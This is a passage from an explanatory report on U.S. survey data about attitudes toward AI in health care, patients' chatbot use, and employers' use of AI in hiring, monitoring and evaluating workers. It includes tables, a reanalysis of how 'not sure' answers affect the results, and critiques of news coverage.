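| 18–29 | 56% | 68% | 44% | 23% |
| 30–49 | 57% | 60% | 42% | 29% |
| 50–64 | 64% | 55% | 35% | 34% |
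| 65+ | 64% | 57% | 35% | 34% |

Adults under 30 went from the least uncomfortable age group to the most uncomfortable. The new "not sure" option cannot explain this, since it could only have reduced the share answering "uncomfortable". The share of young adults expecting worse outcomes also rose, from 29% to 45%, while older adults became more hopeful. Young adults shifted the same way on Pew's question about concern and excitement over AI in daily life.

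Pasquini's web version of *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that 47% of people expected AI to harm the relationship between patients and doctors, down from 57% in the February 2023 report, though many people were unsure this time. About half expected AI to make health information less secure, up from 37%.

The 2026 survey also asked directly about human oversight, which the 2022 question had left vague. For translation, 52% of respondents would accept AI if a human did a final review, and another 26% would accept it working alone. About half or more would accept AI with human review for analyzing scans and lab tests. For decisions on insurance claims, only 5% would let AI work alone, and 46% did not want it used at all. These answers support Tyson's distinction between AI that helps and AI that makes the final decision.

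A smaller survey found a clearer decline. In a January 2026 poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University's medical center, 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Becker's, a health care trade publisher, reported the results in *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises*.

For many patients, the question still is or seems hypothetical. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) reported in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that in June 2026 only 16% knew of a provider using AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% were not sure. Most (72%) thought it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about AI use, and 63% wanted more say over whether AI was used.

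### Patients' own use of chatbots

Asking a chatbot about a symptom is different from having a doctor who relies on AI, because the patient chooses to ask and can ignore the answer. Four recent surveys measured how many Americans use AI this way. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS, cites three of them, including one by the health policy organization KFF. The fourth is Pew's June 2026 survey.

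| Survey | What it counted | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2025 | Get health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| West Health–Gallup, late 2025 | Used AI for health information or advice in the past 30 days | about 25% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | Sought health information from AI in the past year | about 30% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

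The figures rise over time, but the surveys counted different things, so the table is poor evidence of growth over those months. Chatbots had not replaced doctors either. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reported that, in Pew's October survey of 5,111 adults, 85% got health information from providers at least sometimes. In the KFF poll, about 80% had consulted a professional in the past year.

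Speed was the most common reason for using chatbots for health in June 2026, mentioned by 28% of all adults, according to Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. Cost and access also matter to some people. About three in ten recent users in the Gallup poll did not want to pay for a doctor's visit.

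Among people who use chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. Healthcare Dive reported that in Pew's October survey, only 18% of users rated the information extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found chatbots very convenient. In the KFF poll, about three-quarters of all adults were at least somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information people give to AI tools.

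The gap between using AI for one's own health and being comfortable with a doctor using it is widest among the young. In June 2026, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, but only 23% were comfortable with their doctor using AI. So at least 21% of adults under 30, or nearly half of those who used chatbots for health, did so without being comfortable with their doctor using AI. One plausible reason is that they want control, given how many people want more say over AI in their care.

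In 2022, 20% of adults said they would want a chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. By February 2026, 10% used chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The first figure measures hypothetical interest in a specially designed product and the second measures actual use of any chatbot, so they do not show a fall in demand.

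Americans still have a poor opinion of using chatbots for emotional support. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought they did more to help. The figures were 36% and 17% for depression, and 29% and 22% for stress. About three in ten were unsure in each case. Adults under 30 were the most negative about loneliness, with 49% saying chatbots did more to hurt, yet Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that they were also the most likely to turn to chatbots for support.

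## The April report on AI in hiring and evaluating workers

Pew's third report covers how employers use AI to hire, monitor and evaluate workers. In the December 2022 survey, 61% of respondents had heard nothing about employers using AI in hiring, 32% had heard a little and 7% had heard a lot. Similarly, 62% had heard nothing about AI that monitors workers.

### Hiring, promotion and firing

Pew asked whether people favored or opposed employers using AI in four kinds of decision. These are the results from Rainie and colleagues:

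| Decision | Favor | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing job applications | 28% | 41% | 30% |
| Deciding whether someone gets a promotion | 22% | 47% | 30% |
| Deciding whether to fire someone | 14% | 55% | 29% |
| Making a final hiring decision | 7% | 71% | 22% |

Rainie and colleagues link the result on final hiring decisions to a theme in Pew's earlier research, that people don't like letting a computer program make the final decision. That can't be the whole explanation, because opponents still outnumbered supporters when the employer made the decision using "information collected and analyzed by artificial intelligence" about how people were doing their jobs. The ratio was two to one for decisions on promotion and four to one for decisions on firing. The two questions differed only in the outcome, so the extra opposition to firing probably comes from what the worker stands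 to lose.

The order of the questions may also have had a small effect. Pew Research Center's *Wave 119 Internet & Science Topline* (2023) includes a note that promotion and firing appeared in random order, but no such note for reviewing applications and making a final decision. If everyone saw reviewing applications, the milder use, first, the final decision may have looked worse by contrast. The 30-point gap in opposition is probably too large for this effect to explain much of it.

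Full-time workers were more likely to oppose AI making the final hiring decision (76%) than part-time workers (69%) or adults not working for pay (65%).

### Monitoring and face recognition

Opinion on monitoring depended heavily on what the employer wanted to watch. The last three rows of the table come from separate questions about face recognition, which Pew described as technology that identifies people by scanning their faces.

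| Use by employers | Favor | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring driving on company trips | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| Analyzing how retail workers interact with customers | 34% | 37% | 28% |
| Evaluating how well people do their jobs | 31% | 39% | 29% |
| Recording what people do on work computers | 27% | 51% | 22% |
| Tracking when office workers are at their desks | 20% | 56% | 24% |
| Tracking workers' movements | 15% | 61% | 23% |
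| Face recognition to record attendance | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Face recognition to track breaks | 25% | 52% | 22% |
| Face recognition to analyze expressions | 9% | 70% | 20% |

Of the nine uses, only monitoring drivers and recording attendance with face recognition had more supporters than opponents. Pew did not ask people for their reasons, but they may have supported the first because it has an obvious safety purpose and the second because it replaces a time clock that many workplaces already have. Desk tracking also records whether someone has turned up, but it had less than half as much support as face recognition for attendance, perhaps because it goes on all day.

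Pew asked what would happen if employers used AI to collect and analyze information about workers. Workers would feel inappropriately watched, according to 81% of respondents, including 52% who were sure of it, and 66% thought employers would misuse the information. Fewer expected benefits such as better workplace security (49%), less inappropriate behavior (46%) and higher profits (38%). Another 39% were unsure about profits. If employers used face recognition, 73% expected it to misread expressions, 53% to mistake one worker for another and 51% to recognize some skin tones better than others.

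Some adults favored monitoring even though they expected workers to feel watched. Since 81% expected that feeling and 43% favored monitoring drivers, at least 24% held both views.

Young adults objected to monitoring much more than older adults did. Among those under 30, 64% opposed AI that records what people do on their work computers, compared with 38% of those 65 and over. Sixty-eight percent of full-time workers opposed tracking workers' movements, compared with 54% of people not working. Opposition to this tracking was also higher among Asian (71%) and White adults (63%) than among Black (58%) and Hispanic adults (54%), though the Asian sample was small.

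### Applying for a job where AI helps decide

Pew then asked people whether they would want to apply to an employer that uses AI "to help make hiring decisions" if they were looking for work. Two-thirds (66%) said no and 32% said yes.

The question was hypothetical for most respondents, as only 26% had applied for a job in the past year. It also asked what people would want, but someone who needs work may apply to an employer whose methods they dislike. Some who said yes were in that position, including a woman in her 20s who wrote, "It's not like I have much of a choice."

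Pew asked people to give their main reason in their own words and sorted the answers into categories. The most common were:

| Would not want to apply | | Would want to apply | |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would miss the human factor | 44% | AI would be fair and objective | 28% |
| AI makes mistakes or has design flaws | 10% | AI's involvement would not stop them | 14% |
| They distrust AI or technology | 5% | AI would be thorough and accurate | 9% |
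| They would be at a disadvantage | 4% | They would benefit personally | 4% |
| No reason given | 31% | No reason given | 29% |

Some people who cited the human factor thought a program would overlook patience or kindness, and others wanted to meet their future employer. A bartender in her 50s doubted that AI would notice the social skills her job needs. Only 3% of those unwilling to apply gave bias or discrimination as their main reason, so fairness was a much more common argument for AI than against it. But only 32% of adults were willing to apply, while 66% were not. As shares of all adults, about 29% (0.66 × 44%) rejected such employers mainly because of the human factor, and about 9% (0.32 × 28%) would want to apply mainly because they thought AI would be fair.

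Women (70%) were more likely than men (61%) to say they would not want to apply, and adults aged 50 and over (69%) were more likely to say so than younger adults (63%). On the monitoring questions, by contrast, younger adults were more opposed. People who had heard a lot about AI in hiring were the most open to applying, though 52% of them still would not want to. As in health care, this doesn't show that learning about the technology makes people more open to it.

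### How a "not sure" option changes the results

The questions on favoring or opposing AI included a "not sure" answer, which 20% to 30% of people chose each time. The question about applying had no such answer, and only 2% skipped it. This difference probably makes the results look further apart than they are.

On the face of it, 41% opposed AI reviewing applications but 66% would not want to apply where AI helped decide, a gap of 25 points. Leaving out everyone who was unsure or gave no answer makes the gap much smaller:

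Reviewing applications: 41 / (41 + 28) ≈ 59% opposed

Applying: 66 / (66 + 32) ≈ 67% unwilling

The remaining 8 points could come from the question being more personal, or from helping to make a decision sounding more serious than reviewing an application. This calculation assumes that people who were unsure would have split the same way as everyone else, which nobody can check. If Pew had left out "not sure" and everyone had answered, opposition to AI reviewing applications could have been anywhere from 41% to 71%.

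Letting respondents say they were unsure makes less difference to the strongest results. Even if everyone who was unsure had been in favor, 71% would still have opposed AI making a final hiring decision and 55% would have opposed its use in firing. For promotion, opposition would have been between 47% and 77%, so whether a majority opposed it depends on how the unsure respondents would have answered.

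### Where people expected AI to do better than humans

Many people who did not want AI in hiring still thought it would be better than humans at one part of the job.

| Task | AI better | AI worse | About the same | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating all applicants in the same way | 47% | 15% | 14% | 23% |
| Identifying well-qualified applicants | 27% | 23% | 26% | 23% |
| Seeing potential in applicants who may not fit the job description | 17% | 44% | 14% | 25% |
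| Working out who would get on with coworkers | 13% | 43% | 16% | 28% |

Treating all applicants the same way can still be unfair. A program that rejects everyone with a gap in their work history is consistent, but it could be unfair to people who stopped work to raise children. So the 47% who expected AI to be more consistent may include people who thought it would apply a bad rule to everyone.

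People were also less confident that AI would evaluate existing staff consistently. 41% thought that using AI to analyze how workers do their jobs would lead to everyone being evaluated in the same way, and 35% thought it would not. However, that question did not compare AI with human managers, and a person can think AI is more consistent than a manager without expecting it to be fully consistent.

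### Racial bias in hiring and evaluation

Most adults thought bias based on race or ethnicity was a problem in hiring, with 37% calling it a major problem and 42% a minor one. Pew asked only this 79% whether more use of AI would help. Of these 8,911 respondents, 53% expected the problem to get better, 13% worse, and 32% no change.

The hopeful group is a majority of those who saw a problem, but a minority of the public:

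0.79 × 53% ≈ 42% of all adults

Another 10% of adults saw a problem and expected AI to make it worse. The remaining adults include the 19% who saw no problem, whom Pew did not ask about AI's effect. Pew had asked everyone in the health care survey about AI's effect on bias, so the two surveys' results are comparable only among people who saw a problem.

Black adults were about twice as likely as White adults to call bias in hiring a major problem (64% compared with 30%). Among Black adults who saw a problem, 47% expected AI to help and 20% expected it to hurt. About one in ten of the White, Hispanic and Asian adults who saw a problem expected it to hurt.

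People were slightly less hopeful that AI would reduce racial bias in performance evaluations. Of the 74% of adults who saw such bias as a problem, 46% (about a third of all adults) thought AI would reduce it. Within that 74%, 70% of those who favored using AI in promotion decisions expected it to reduce bias, compared with 34% of those who opposed its use. People may support AI because they think it is fair, or already liking AI may lead them to think so.

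### A major impact on workers, but not on me

Before the questions on hiring, Pew asked how much AI in the workplace would affect various people over the next 20 years. A majority (62%) expected a major impact on workers generally, but only 28% expected one on themselves. Pew put this gap in the report's subtitle, and its press release presented the general and personal effects before the hiring results (Pew Research Center, 2023).

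The two figures are less contradictory than they appear. About 39% of adults had no paid work, including 21% who were retired, and a retired person can reasonably expect to escape changes in the workplace. But this explains only part of the gap. Even if nobody without a job had expected a major personal impact, the share among workers would have been

28 / 0.60 ≈ 47%

which is still well below 62%. People may also think their own job is safer than most, or know too little about AI to say how it would affect them.

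An impact can be good or bad, so Pew also asked whether AI would help or hurt.

| Effect over 20 years | Help more than hurt | Equally help and hurt | Hurt more than help | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers generally | 13% | 32% | 32% | 22% |
| You, personally | 16% | 30% | 15% | 38% |
| The US economy | 19% | 34% | 20% | 27% |

People who expected AI to hurt workers in general more than help them outnumbered those who expected the opposite by more than two to one. People were evenly divided, and much less sure, about how AI would affect them personally. Pew Research Center found almost the same balance among working adults, with 19% expecting AI to help them more than hurt them and 17% expecting the opposite.

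### How the press covered the report

Several news stories reported the numbers correctly but misdescribed what they measured. UPI (2023) opened by saying that a majority of Americans were worried about AI's effect on the workforce, citing the 62% who expected a major impact. Only 32% said AI would hurt workers more than help them. UPI also wrote that 28% thought AI would affect them personally, but that was the share expecting a major impact, and another 35% expected a minor one.

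News outlets reported the question about applying least accurately. Pew had described AI that helps to make decisions. UPI wrote that AI was "significantly involved" in hiring, and Burton and Confino (2023) dropped "help" in *Thinking of using A.I. in hiring?*, a Fortune newsletter. They also reported that 71% were "totally opposed" to AI making the final decision, although Pew had not measured how strongly people felt. Their headline warned employers that they might lose candidates, but a question about what people would want can't establish that.

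Crouse (2023), in *66% of Americans Would Not Want AI to Help Make Hiring Decisions*, kept the word "help" but presented people's unwillingness to apply for such jobs as opposition to the practice itself. She also reported that 32% of Black respondents were not sure whether AI would reduce bias, but the question had no "not sure" answer, so these must be mostly people who expected no change. The Hill's headline, *Americans Don't Want AI To Decide If They Get A Job*, is closer to the survey, because 71% opposed AI making the final hiring decision.

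The most serious error was a misquotation in International Business Times' *US Employees Concerned Over Use Of AI In Hiring, Evaluating Performance*. Rainie and colleagues wrote that "larger shares of Americans than not believe" AI will significantly affect workers. The article changed this to "larger shares of Americans don't believe" it, which is the opposite, though it correctly reported that about six in ten expected a major effect.

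International Business Times also described the respondents as employees, and The Hill and Fortune presented the findings as the views of workers, but the survey covered all adults. This mistake did not exaggerate the opposition, since 75% of people with jobs opposed AI making final hiring decisions, compared with 71% of all adults.

MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, listed monitoring drivers among the uses that people were against, though more people favored it than opposed it. It also warned readers that the December 2022 fieldwork date was the study's "one big limitation". Virtualization Review's coverage was largely accurate. The Hill mentioned that governments were concerned about AI in hiring but did not name any official who had cited Pew's findings.

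### Later surveys of AI at work

Pew studied AI in the workplace again in October 2024, surveying 5,273 workers. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025) reports that 52% felt worried about how employers might use AI in future, 36% hopeful, 33% overwhelmed and 29% excited. Workers could choose more than one feeling. Lin and Parker do not cover the use of AI to hire or monitor workers, so their results can't show whether opposition to either has changed.

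Pew asked workers how AI would affect their own job opportunities in the long run. Only 6% expected more opportunities, while 32% expected fewer and 31% expected little difference. These answers are hard to compare with the even balance of 2022, when Pew asked whether AI would help or hurt people, so what looks like a sharp turn toward pessimism may reflect the new question. A worker could expect AI to make the job easier and still think there would be fewer openings.

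Lin and Parker also report that workers who used AI in their jobs were more likely than nonusers to expect fewer opportunities (42% versus 30%). Much of that difference comes from the 21% of nonusers who had never heard of AI at work and so gave no opinion. Among the other nonusers, the share is about 38% (30 / 0.79), close to the 42% for users.

By 2026, Pew was asking about AI's effects in general, not only in the workplace. In Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted that February, 40% of respondents expected a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one. People were still more hopeful about themselves than about society, but more of them now expected AI to harm them than to benefit them. Because the question's wording changed, these results don't measure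 a shift since 2022.

Pew Research Center has asked U.S. adults the same question about AI and jobs more than once. In June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to Pew's August analysis of young adults' views. Among people under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Some people in other countries also expect job losses. Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, describes a 37-country survey in which this expectation was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones.

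More people also have direct experience of AI at work now, though estimates vary with the question. The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew figure of 21% of workers using AI in their jobs, up from 16% in 2024. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 38% of workers said they ever used chatbots for tasks at work. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) covers a study by Gallup and two nonprofit organizations, which found that 28% of employees used AI weekly.

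Workers remain much less worried about losing their own jobs soon than the public is about jobs in general. In a February 2026 Gallup poll reported by LatestLY (2026), 18% of workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. Gallup asked about a much shorter period than the 20 years in Pew's question, so some workers who felt safe for the next five years may have expected to lose their jobs later.
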